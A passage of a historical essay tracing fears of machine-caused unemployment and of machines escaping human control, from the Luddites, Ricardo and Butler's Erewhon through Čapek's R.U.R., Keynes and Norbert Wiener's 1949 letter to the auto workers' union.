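# Fear of job loss and fear of extinction: how the risk from machines moved from fiction to public policy

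## Two fears about machines before the word "robot", 1811–1919

For more than two centuries, people have feared that machines will do their work and leave them without a living. They have also feared that machines will escape human control and eventually rule, replace or destroy humanity. Both fears are older than the computer and the word "robot", which the Czech writer Karel Čapek brought into use with a play in 1920.

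Workers fear what economists call technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises because machines save labour faster than displaced people find new work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct a machine system whose actions matter to them. At its worst, it would be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All three terms came after this period (John Maynard Keynes made "technological unemployment" familiar in 1930), but they fit what people were already arguing about.

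When a machine displaces workers, they lose wages, skills and often their standing in the town, while the machine's owner and the buyers of cheaper goods gain. Fear of job loss therefore sets some people against others. Loss of control would leave no such winners, since the owner would lose command of the machine along with everyone else. People can sometimes repair the damage from job loss, because a displaced knitter or his children may find another trade and a parliament can regulate or compensate, but nobody can recover from extinction. Those who warn about the end of human control must therefore persuade others before it has happened even once, whereas people can count the jobless after each new machine arrives.

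### The machine-breakers and Parliament

Early in 1811, framework knitters in Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and pulled the jack-wires out of certain stocking frames, which stopped the frames without wrecking them. On 11 March a crowd there smashed fifty frames. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) follows the attacks from these villages to the woollen towns of Yorkshire and the cotton towns of Lancashire and Cheshire. Threatening letters were signed by Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who was told to adjust the needles of his frame and flattened them with a hammer instead. "Luddite" has since come to mean anyone who hates technology, which describes the original Luddites poorly.

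The Nottinghamshire knitters had worked with machines all their lives. Most rented their frames and paid whether or not they had work. They objected to employers using wide frames to make flat cloth, which was then cut up and sewn into stockings. A proper stocking came off the frame as a single tube. The "cut-ups" were cheap and shoddy, and women and apprentices could make them with little training. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) adds a grievance about "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. When Luddites forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they broke every wide frame and left the standard ones alone. They also broke the furniture, in revenge for being shot at when they arrived. The knitters claimed legal authority from a charter of Charles II that allowed the destruction of frames making fraudulent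 goods.

The Yorkshire Luddites were closer to the popular picture. They were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting its nap with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame threatened to eliminate their trade. They destroyed frames in small workshops through the early spring of 1812. In April, they attacked the fortified Rawfolds mill but failed, and two of them were fatally wounded. Later that month, Luddites shot and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner who had invested heavily in the machines. In Lancashire, Luddites targeted power looms, and attacks on factories overlapped with food riots. A crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

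Machines were not the only cause of this distress. War had closed European markets, American ports had shut to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were bad. Binfield argues that machinery was the most accessible target for anger but not its main cause. He notes that the movement ended as the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices eased and some employers made concessions on wages, while soldiers and spies suppressed what remained of it. Outbreaks returned in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816. His argument fits the stocking trade better than it fits the croppers, who had correctly identified the machine that would make them redundant.

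In February 1812 the government proposed the death penalty for frame-breaking, which already carried up to fourteen years' transportation. Hansard's *HL Deb 27 February 1812* contains both sides of an argument about machines and jobs that economists were still having a century later. Lord Byron, in his first speech to the House, described frames on which one man did the work of many, so that "the superfluous labourers were thrown out of employment". He granted that when trade was good the same machines might have enriched the master without hurting the servant, and he blamed eighteen years of war policy for the deeper distress. The Lord Chancellor replied that the rioters misunderstood their own interests. The Earl of Lauderdale agreed with him on that point, though he opposed rushing the bill. He said that "in a very short time" after any improvement, the trade needed more labour than before.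 Neither man offered figures. The Lords refused to adjourn by 32 votes to 17, and the bill was law by early March.

Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would refuse to testify if their evidence could hang a man, and Randall judges that the Act was as useless for prosecution as the earlier law. Slaw's *Luddites and the Law*, which reprints the text, reports an understanding that no court ever convicted anyone under it. The authorities had other capital laws, and at York in January 1813 they hanged seventeen men, according to the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, and transported others. Troops mattered at least as much, and EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts their number at about thirteen thousand.

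The knitters also tried lawful means, collecting signatures for a bill to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, thought their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning the followers of Adam Smith. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812.

### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo, the most influential of those disciples, held much the same opinion as Lauderdale for years. He retracted it in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter begins with his admission that he had supported doctrines he now thought wrong.

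Ricardo's earlier argument used the stocking trade as an example. If a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but buyers wanted only twice as many, some knitters would lose their jobs. The capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner, wanting a return, would use it to hire people to make something else. Wages would hold up, and everyone would get cheaper stockings. Ricardo later came to think that the money that once paid wages might have been spent on the machine, leaving less to hire workers with.

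He gave a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to spend on himself, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital. One year he has half the workers build a machine.

| | Before | Building year | Afterwards |
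|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 at year's end | £14,500 |

In the year the machine is built, the wage bill stays the same, but the workers produce only half the usual food because the other half of their labour goes into the machine, which is worth £7,500. After taking his £2,000 profit, the capitalist has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still £20,000, and the smaller workforce, with the machine, still earns him £2,000 a year. His workers together have lost £7,500 a year in wages, well over half of their previous total.

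Ricardo distinguished gross produce, which is everything the workers make in a year, from net produce, which is what remains for profit and rent after the capitalist has replaced what he used up. He argued that a machine can maintain or raise the net produce, which owners care about, while shrinking the gross produce, on which employment depends. He concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

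The example assumes that the fund available for wages fixes the demand for labour, and that the machine arrives all at once, paid for with money that would otherwise have hired people. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt it with modern production theory and identified two sets of assumptions under which it works. One set requires the invention to concern a "non-basic" good, meaning one that is not used, directly or indirectly, in making everything else. Ricardo therefore showed that a profitable machine can leave workers redundant, not that machines usually do. He added a second case in which workers can lose their jobs even though the gross produce may grow. A farmer who finds it more profitable to spend the food of fifty labourers on horses will buy the horses, and the men must look for work elsewhere unless his income rises enough to keep them as well.

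### Why economists expected the work to come back

Ricardo opposed discouraging machinery, and the same chapter contains most of what became the standard reply to the fear of job loss. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, buyers have money left over to spend on more cloth or other things, which somebody has to make. Ricardo cited Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food while nothing limits the desire for clothes, houses and furniture. Owners, too, can live as well as before on less money and save the difference, and in his scheme new savings go to hiring new workers. Workers must also build and tend the machines. Ricardo admitted that his example had exaggerated the speed of the change. Inventions come gradually, and employers mostly pay for them out of new savings rather than existing wages.

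He also argued that if a country refuses machines, its capital will move to countries that allow them. A new machine used at home slows the growth in demand for labour, but when capital moves abroad, all the demand it supported at home disappears.

This claim is about the total amount of work, over a period that nobody specified. Ricardo wrote that "a portion" of the people thrown out of work would find employment later, and that full recovery depended on how much the machine increased production. He listed domestic service among the likely new jobs. A forty-year-old Yorkshire cropper could accept the whole argument and still be ruined, because the new work might be in another town, pay less, require skills he had never learned, or not come until his son's generation. Lauderdale had promised the displaced workers themselves more work "in a very short time", but nothing in Ricardo's chapter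 supports so strong a promise. Much of the later dispute about technological unemployment has been about this difference between the effect on total employment and the effect on the person who loses the job.

### Frankenstein and the Book of the Machines

In these years, fear of losing control appeared in books rather than in petitions or riots. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student, Victor Frankenstein, assembles a being and brings it to life, then runs away in horror. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, is hated everywhere it goes, and takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. It is not a machine, and it threatens only one household. But when it asks for a mate, Victor half builds her, then tears her apart because he fears the two might breed a "race of devils" and endanger the whole human species. The idea that a maker may owe it to everyone else not to finish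 the work is the part of the novel closest to later arguments about existential risk.

Samuel Butler moved the threat to machinery. He was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, where he had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving and, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, had already published a dialogue about it. On 13 June 1863, The Press, of Christchurch, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. In a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler traced his satirical novel back to the letter. In the novel, a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed all their recent inventions long ago, persuaded by a treatise called "The Book of the Machines".

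Butler noted that plants and animals took ages to develop, while machines went from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, in a tiny fraction of that time. He thought machines went through something like evolution, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. This process could make machines smaller and more delicate as well as larger, and his example was the watch, which descended from clumsy clocks. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for them what intellect had done for humanity. The treatise in *Erewhon* includes a reply to the objection that no machine is conscious: a mollusc has hardly any consciousness either, and the ancestors of human beings once had no more.

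Butler conceded that steam engines cannot breed and that machines would depend on people for the survival of their kind until they developed their own means of reproducing. He did not think this made people safe. The treatise compares machines to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. People do for machines what the bee does for clover. They build each new generation, and they do it eagerly because every improvement is profitable.

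The last part of the argument is that people depend on machines. More of them spend their lives tending machines each year, and a population that machines feed and clothe could not survive their sudden removal. According to the treatise, humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more. The letter of 1863 calls for "war to the death" on every machine at once, then adds that readers who find this impossible have shown that their servitude has already begun.

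That ending is not quite sound, because a society that cannot give up all its machines may still be able to switch off, redesign or ban any one of them. Butler argues more convincingly that people could become subject to machines without anyone choosing it, since each step is in somebody's interest. Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad gives a commercial reason why a country might find it hard to stop on its own. *Erewhon* also includes an opponent, who replies that machines are extra limbs people have added to their own bodies. On that view, a better machine makes a more capable human being, so there is no rival species to fear.

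Butler's future is also milder than his call to war suggests. He expected people to live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, well fed and probably better off than before, because the machines would need them. Humanity would survive but lose control. This may still count as an existential catastrophe under the definition given earlier, as a permanent loss of prospects, and people would be comfortable only as long as the machines needed them. No one in this future is out of work. Unlike the knitters of Arnold, who had too little work, Butler's people have too much, because they have to stoke and repair the machines.

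Samuel Butler seems not to have believed his conclusion, though he took great trouble to make it hard to refute. His letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 calls the theory "obviously absurd" and says that he first worked it out "for mere fun". By the time he wrote *Erewhon*, he was aiming it at Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that he thought relied on the same kind of loose comparison. He wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. He had good reason to play down the content to Darwin, whom he revered, because some critics had read the chapters as mockery of natural selection. Still, the disclaimer is explicit, and he later printed one in the second edition. Alan Turing was serious when he cited *Erewhon* in 1951 and predicted that machines would take control.

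## R.U.R.: the play that joined job loss to extinction, 1920–1923

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, artificial workers take over the world's jobs, then fill its armies, and finally kill every human being except one builder. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, the company that makes and sells the workers. Samuel Butler had also imagined people losing control of their machines, but in his future they work harder than ever. Čapek was a newspaper columnist and story writer with close ties to the leaders of the new Czechoslovak republic.

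Early audiences in Britain and America knew the play from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), an English version by the translator Paul Selver and the theatre manager Nigel Playfair. It lacks several passages found in *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 1921), some of which matter to the argument. David Wyllie later translated the 1921 text in full.

### A word for forced labour

Čapek first thought of calling his artificial workers *laboři*, from the word for labour. His brother Josef, a painter who often worked with him, suggested *roboti*. Karel liked to recall that Josef was painting at the time, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. *Robota* is Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Bohemia abolished serfdom only in 1848, so serfdom was within living memory when the play opened. The Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted in Blackbird's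 *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), derives the English word *robot* from the play.

The first robots were made of a substance that behaves like living tissue, not of metal. In the play, old Rossum discovers the substance, and his company kneads it into a paste in batches that each make a thousand Robots. The factory has vats for livers and brains and a mill for spinning nerves and veins. The Robots look so human that Helena Glory, a visitor to the factory, mistakes a Robot typist for a woman and then mistakes the human managers for Robots.

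The National Theatre in Prague had planned to stage the play first but had to postpone its production. An amateur society in the provincial town of Hradec Králové, under its director Bedřich Stein, ignored instructions to wait and performed it on 2 January 1921. A local newspaper therefore published the first review, which called both the story and the performance "quite impressive". The National Theatre fined the society heavily and opened its own production on 25 January.

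### From cheap labour to extinction

Helena has come to the company's island on behalf of a league that wants to free the Robots. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells her how the business began. Old Rossum wanted to make a man to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, thought the best worker was the cheapest, and he left out everything a worker could do without, such as playing the piano or feeling happy. A Robot now costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years before. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Any factory that does not buy Robots will fail, so factories buy them and dismiss their workers.

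Ricardo had expected buyers to spend what they saved on cheaper goods on other things, creating new work. Čapek ruled this out by making his Robots universal. They lay bricks, keep accounts, type letters in four languages and grow corn on the Argentine pampas, so they will also make whatever people decide to buy next. On the company's figures, a man would have to accept about 0.3 cents an hour to be as cheap as a Robot. Bread costs two cents a pound, so he would have to work nearly seven hours to buy a pound.

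Alquist, the company's builder, objects that all the workers in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees and, unlike Lauderdale with the knitters in 1812, promises them no new jobs. He says that within ten years Robots will produce so much that goods will cost practically nothing, so people will no longer need jobs and will be free to spend their lives perfecting themselves. His forecast depends on somebody passing the savings on to people without wages, and on those people surviving until then. Busman, the commercial manager, expects prices to fall to a tenth of their current level. If the cost of running a Robot fell with them, a worker who had to match that cost would be no better off.

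Displaced workmen in America revolt and smash Robots, much as the croppers of Yorkshire had smashed shearing frames. In 1812 the British government sent soldiers to protect the machines, but in the play people give the Robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments then begin to buy Robots as soldiers. By the second act, ten years later, newspapers report that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on their commander's orders, and that Robot infantry have fired on a crowd in Madrid. This is where losing work leads most directly to losing control, because people first armed the Robots to put down the unemployed.

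Arming the Robots made sense only if they would always obey, and the company had some reason to think they would. It had let nearly a hundred missionaries, anarchists and other reformers preach to them, and the Robots remembered every word but did nothing about it. These were ordinary Robots, though, and Dr Gall, the head of research, later changed the design without telling his colleagues, so they didn't know that the earlier evidence no longer applied.

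Meanwhile people have stopped having children. A newspaper reports, apparently not for the first time, that no births were recorded anywhere that week. Gall admits that scientists do not understand why, though he suspects Robots have caused it by making people superfluous. The paradise Domin promised has arrived, and Alquist calls it a curse in a furious speech that appears in the full text but not in the 1923 English version. He says that nobody has to work, care for children or even reach out a hand for food, and that women will not bear children to men who are no longer needed.

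Universal infertility is the weakest step in the plot. Prosperity and idleness may lower a birth rate, but neither explains why births fall to zero worldwide. Engelsberg Ideas notes that Czech births had declined after the First World War, so Czechs had a more ordinary reason to worry about them. Infertility still has a purpose in the play, because it means humanity would die out even if every Robot stayed obedient.

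Čapek gives a better account of why nobody stops production. In the English version of 1923, Gall tells Helena that the universities have petitioned for limits on the number of Robots, warning that mankind will otherwise become extinct. The company's shareholders refuse. Governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers order them "like mad". No one dares to call for a complete halt because the public finds Robots convenient and would stone him to death. All this could happen without evil Robots or stupid people, as long as each government, factory and household would suffer by giving up its Robots alone. Ricardo gave the same warning about countries that refuse machines. Researchers in the 2020s would call this kind of decline gradual disempowerment.

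The Robots' desire to rebel has a separate cause. Because they feel so little pain, they break their hands in machinery, and Gall gives them pain nerves purely to reduce the damage. He also makes a few hundred of them more irritable, partly because Helena wants the Robots to be more like people. One of these is Radius, who works in the factory library. He smashes some statues, refuses to work, and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Radius's heart flutters with fear when Gall tells him he is about to be ground to powder. Helena asks whether Radius has a soul, and Gall replies that he has "something nasty".

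Čapek assumes here, without good reason, that an intelligent worker without feelings is safe and that one with feelings will want to rule. Robots with no feelings had already massacred civilians because an officer told them to, and a Robot that could suffer might want only rest or kinder treatment. It is also unclear how a few hundred altered Robots could lead millions that have no will of their own. The full text gives a clue when Gall mentions that his best Robot, Damon, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the first Robot organisation appears. Damon is not in the 1923 version, so English-speaking audiences had no explanation for the outbreak at Le Havre.

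By this time the Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering the death of every man and woman. The managers on the island, who have had no news for days, celebrate when the regular mail boat arrives on time, because they take a working timetable as proof that people are still in charge. The boat carries only bales of the Robots' leaflets. Domin has been planning to build a factory in every country, each making Robots that hate those of every other country, but it is too late to divide them.

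He has one more advantage, because Robots wear out after about twenty years and only the company knows how to make them. He had planned to escape with old Rossum's manuscript and dictate terms, but Helena burned it that morning to put an end to the Robots and save the human race. Nobody had told her that the managers were counting on it. The Robots kill everyone on the island except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They order him to rediscover the formula, but he cannot. In the last scene, two of Gall's advanced Robots fall in love, and Alquist sees in them a new Adam and Eve.

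Humanity in *R.U.R.* is dying from both infertility and the Robots' revolt. Without Gall's experiment there would be no revolt, but people would still have no children. Even if people were fertile, the Robots would still have the weapons and the numbers when the ones Gall altered turned against their makers. Unemployment contributes to both outcomes, because people arm the Robots against the jobless and, if Gall and Alquist are right, stop reproducing once nobody needs their labour.

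### New York and the English text

The Theatre Guild, an avant-garde company, opened *R.U.R.* in New York in October 1922. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012), drawing on newspapers of the time, reports that the play ran until March 1923 and reached more than 180 performances. By the New York Times's estimate, any play with a hundred performances had probably made money. Within two weeks of the opening, Chicago's Czech theatres were performing it too, apparently independently. One audience there sat in near silence until five past midnight. Productions followed in London, Paris and Los Angeles in 1923.

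New York saw a free adaptation. Besides removing the character Damon and Alquist's speech about sterility, the English version cut most of Alquist's speech at the end of the play. The Czech title page, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's edition of *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 2004), calls the play a "collective drama" with an introductory comedy, while the English one calls it a "fantastic melodrama". It is hard to know who was responsible for the changes. Selver may have worked from the first edition, which Čapek revised in 1921. Playfair then adapted the translation for the stage, and the Theatre Guild claimed to have made changes in rehearsal. In June 1923 Čapek sent the final lines to Edward Marsh, an English patron of the arts, and complained that the English version had suppressed them.

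### Whom the critics saw in the Robots

Reviewers disagreed about the play's quality. Several enjoyed the opening but found the later acts heavy or sentimental, and John Corbin of the New York Times thought the main theme, "whatever it is", got lost. They disagreed more sharply about the Robots. Higbie, a labour historian, found that mainstream reviewers generally sided with the human characters, while labour writers identified to some degree with the Robots.

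Corbin saw the Russian Revolution in the play. He connected the play with *The Revolt Against Civilization* (1922), a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who believed that biologically inferior people caused revolutions and that charity had allowed such people to multiply. Corbin thought the enemy of civilisation was "not the machine, but the mechanized human being", someone whose intelligence and sympathy factory work had stunted. Robert Allerton Parker wrote in the Independent that the Robots were a good symbol of a working class that threatened to overwhelm civilisation by its numbers. He therefore thought the play was wrong to make the Robots unable to reproduce, since he was frightened by how many children real workers had.

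William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, wrote to the New York Times that R.U.R. was an attack on philanthropy. He argued that employers told workers not to think, and reformers then gave them libraries and taught them to want better things. Russian workers, he wrote, had got rid of their educated class and were now starving because they could not replace it. A critic in the Forum drew the same lesson and wondered what an American dramatist might do with the play if he openly replaced the Robots with Reds.

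Much in the play supports these critics. The manifesto addresses "Robots throughout the world", as Marx and Engels had addressed the workers, and the new organisation consists of Robot workmen, sailors and soldiers. When Domin reads the manifesto, he asks who taught the Robots such phrases. Radius rebels after working in a library, and the victorious Robots cannot make more of themselves because they have killed the people who knew how. But the critics had to ignore other parts of the plot. Robots carried out massacres under human command long before they revolted, and Radius later justifies the slaughter by telling Alquist to read history. Alquist blames the shareholders, whose dividends, he says, are ruining mankind.

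The labour press gave more weight to that accusation. In February 1923, Labor Age recommended the play as a warning to capitalism, but considered Čapek's answer weak on how workers could rule once they were free. Rosa Knuuti reviewed it for the magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union. She wrote that nothing would please employers more than a formula for making standard workers without any of the qualities that interfere with profit. She thought workers would not let themselves be turned into robots, but that industry was moving in that direction. She interpreted the killing of "people" as the removal of the ruling class.

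Knuuti's reading works only if the Robots are the workers, but in the plot they put the workers out of a job. She was right that the Robots distinguish between those who work and those who give orders. Radius despises people for doing nothing but talk, and Alquist survives because he is a builder. Yet the manifesto makes no exception for the poor, and the American workmen who had once smashed Robots presumably died with everyone else.

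Some union leaders used the story more practically. In speeches of the late 1920s, Victor Olander of the Illinois State Federation of Labor compared the play's secret formula to the industrial knowledge that employers were taking away from skilled workers. He also said unions had allowed "a sort of robot" to grow up in American industry by treating machines as competitors and ignoring the unskilled people who operated them. He wanted unions to organise those workers and to fight over the use and control of machines.

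Higbie used published reviews, letters and speeches, which are better evidence of what writers and union officials thought than of what ordinary spectators thought. In these sources, both camps treated the Robots chiefly as representing human workers. They argued about whether the revolt was justified, but hardly discussed whether a company might one day build such beings and lose control of them. Although the play depicted human extinction, most of its first American critics used it to discuss strikes, factories and Russia.

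### Čapek's defence of his robots

Čapek's explanation of the play was closer to the fear of extinction. In 1923 he replied in the London Saturday Review to George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, who had discussed the play in public. Jordan quotes him in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." He called this "the comedy of science". Old Rossum, he wrote, stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century and its wish to do without God. Young Rossum was the modern scientist, who has no interest in metaphysics and treats experiment as a route to industrial production. Neither man wants to harm anyone. The Robots exist because Old Rossum made an extraordinary discovery and Young Rossum cared only about how cheaply he could sell it.

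Čapek changed the play's ending, which in earlier drafts was the Robots' triumph. He explained why in a letter to the actress Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married. Higbie quotes the letter, in which Čapek feared that his warning would save nothing and that "somebody else may lead the ignorant mass man against the world and God". He said that the logical ending had driven him to despair, partly because it seemed to mirror their own thwarted relationship, so he let Robots fall in love and gave the world another chance. Most reviewers hated the new ending, which the Catholic World called "insipid icing", but trade union writers enjoyed it.

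The letter makes it harder to settle the critics' argument by appealing to what Čapek intended. In the Saturday Review he wrote about inventions escaping their inventors, but his private fear of an ignorant mass under a bad leader was similar to Corbin's. He may well have meant both, since the Robots in the play are both a product and a workforce.

By 1935 robots in cartoons, advertisements and stage costumes had become metal machines. Čapek protested in the Czech newspaper Lidové noviny that he had never meant to fill the world with metal dummies full of cogwheels, and that his robots were organic beings. Audiences in 1921 had already watched Robots surround a house and kill almost everyone in it, so Engelsberg Ideas overstates the difference when it argues that the change to metal turned a commentary on what war and industry do to people into a fear of the robots themselves. But the Robots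 of 1921 wore ordinary clothes and looked like factory workers, so spectators could pity them or take their side. Higbie argues that once robots were made of metal, people largely stopped associating them with a workers' revolt.

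## The robot as a taker of jobs, 1923–1966

In the decade after *R.U.R.* closed in New York, the robot changed from a worker who might rebel into a machine that took workers' jobs. Stage costumes show the change. The Theatre Guild's Robots of 1922 wore black trousers and grey tops. In publicity pictures for a 1929 New York production, which Higbie compared with earlier ones, they have riveted helmets and buttons that look like rivets. By 1938, when the BBC televised the play, the Robots had angular metal helmets and shoulder pads.

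### Metal men and canned music

Engineers and showmen were building machines that seemed to fit the word "robot". In 1927 the electrical company Westinghouse produced the Televox, which operated switches remotely in response to a voice. The New York Times called it an "Electrical Man". The magazine Labor Age joked that such workers would be so docile that employers could do without company unions and labour spies. In January 1929 a British showman arrived in New York with "Eric Robot", a man-sized metal figure that resembled a suit of armour and could stand, sit and answer questions. It had the letters R.U.R. across its chest, although Čapek's Robots had bodies of living tissue.

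Neither device threatened anyone's wages, but recorded sound did, because cinemas that had it no longer needed an orchestra. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, ran advertisements condemning the "Robot" and its sponsors for replacing real culture with "canned music". The Nottingham knitters had made much the same complaint about cut-up stockings. Both groups objected to a specific machine and argued that it made a worse product, but the public bought the product anyway.

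On 18 July 1933 the New York Times remarked that the word "robot" had reversed its meaning. It had first meant men reduced to the condition of machines, but people now used it for "machines raised almost to the level of humanity".

Higbie connects the change to a growing worry about mechanisation, especially during the mass unemployment of the 1930s. The dates only partly support this, because the Televox and Eric both appeared before the crash of October 1929, when American unemployment was low. Publicity and showmanship must also have contributed. The Depression then gave unions and cartoonists a reason to draw the metal man towering over the jobless. Companies preferred a friendlier version, and a statue at the World's Fair of 1933 showed a huge robot that seemed to push smaller human figures into the future.

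Standard estimates put American unemployment at about 3 per cent in 1929 and about 25 per cent in 1933. Total output fell by more than a quarter over the same period, and many machines stood idle. If machines had caused the unemployment, factories should have kept producing as much as before with fewer people. Machines did displace musicians and others in these years, but the slump made it much harder for them to find other work.

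### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* began as a lecture at a boys' school in Hampshire in 1928, before the crash, and he spent two years revising it, according to The Japan Times (2024). In the published essay, he told readers that they would soon hear a great deal about "a new disease" called technological unemployment, in which people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it (Keynes, 1930).

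The definition compares two speeds, and Keynes thought the gap between them had opened because progress had been unusually quick. Output per head in American factories had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. He thought farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took within his readers' lifetimes. He also blamed the slump partly on the banks, which had kept interest rates from falling as fast as they should.

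Keynes called all this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" because he expected growth to compound. Capital that grows 2 per cent a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that by 2030 people in the advanced countries would be between four and eight times better off, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

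He then asked what people would do with so much. Some needs, such as food and shelter, are absolute: we feel them whatever our neighbours have. Others exist only because we want to be ahead of them. Keynes admitted that the second kind might have no limit, but he thought societies could satisfy the first, after which people would rather spend their energy on something other than earning. While Ricardo had expected displaced workers to find jobs making other things, Keynes expected that there would eventually be less work to do. He thought people should share it as widely as possible, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

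Harry Domin, the general manager in *R.U.R.*, had promised much the same thing within ten years. Keynes allowed a hundred, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. Like Čapek's builder Alquist, he viewed the prospect with some dread, because human beings had evolved to struggle for a living and might not know how to stop. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to adapt to leisure. But he wrote little about how people would get an income from fifteen hours of work a week if somebody else owned the machines, and Domin's forecast had the same gap.

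Living standards in rich countries rose roughly as Keynes predicted, despite a world war and a much larger population, but working hours fell much less than he expected. Average working time in the United States fell from 2,490 hours a year in 1929 to 1,999 in 1964, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A fifteen-hour week with no holidays would come to 780 hours a year. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the later productivity gains. Keynes's second kind of need is another likely reason, since people who want to keep up with their neighbours will keep working as long as their neighbours do.

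### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

War production ended the unemployment of the 1930s. By 1944 the American unemployment rate was about 1 per cent, although factories were more mechanised than in 1933. The fear of losing jobs to machines returned within a few years, when electronic computers made it seem possible that machines might replace mental as well as physical labour.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics* (1948), a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He also worried about machines that would carry out their instructions too literally, but he wanted to warn trade unions about job loss. After repeatedly failing to interest them, he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, on 13 August 1949, in a letter now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's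 Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). A large corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls, and he had refused to help.

Wiener described to Reuther the system he would have recommended. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed readings into a small, cheap, fast computer, which would turn its results into the movement of shafts. Further sensors would measure that movement and send the readings back to the computer so that it could correct its errors. A manufacturer could adapt the same machine to different jobs by changing the instructions on tape. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees", and his example was a car assembly line.

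Wiener described the threat as replacement "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". People displaced by earlier machines could often move to work that needed eyes, hands and a little sense. Wiener thought that once machines could do that work too, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, but thought large-scale unemployment could come within two years if another war took workers away and forced factories to replace them with machines.

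Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop anyone, because the ideas were "very much in the air" and another engineer would soon offer them. He suggested that the union enter the business itself and keep the profits for labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the technology altogether, Wiener promised to support him. If the union did neither, he would look for an honest employer to entrust it to, though he admitted that he knew of none both honest and strong enough.

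Their correspondence, kept in a folder at Wayne State University, runs to 1952, according to SNAC's *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952*, but it produced no joint plan. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay written for a project on forecasting the effects of AI, quotes a history's claim that union officials never grasped how serious Wiener thought the problem was. Managers paid more attention. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, and reports that many businessmen thought his revolution had already begun.

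His forecast did not come true within the twenty years he gave it. In 1969, at the end of that period, American unemployment was about 3.5 per cent. The same essay argues that he ignored the forces that bring an economy back into balance, and uses hot dogs as an example. Suppose a sausage takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that thirty units produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a sausage, ten units are freed and some of the sausage makers can switch to making buns. The same thirty units then produce fifteen complete hot dogs.

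This is a good answer to the fear of a better sausage machine, but a weaker one to Wiener, who worried about a machine that could also make the buns and would cost less than a living wage to run. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that such machines did not yet exist, so Wiener had misjudged how fast computers would improve and might still be right about what would happen when they did. On that reading, low unemployment in the 1960s showed that his dates were wrong, but did not show what would happen if machines became cheaper than people at nearly everything.

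### Player Piano

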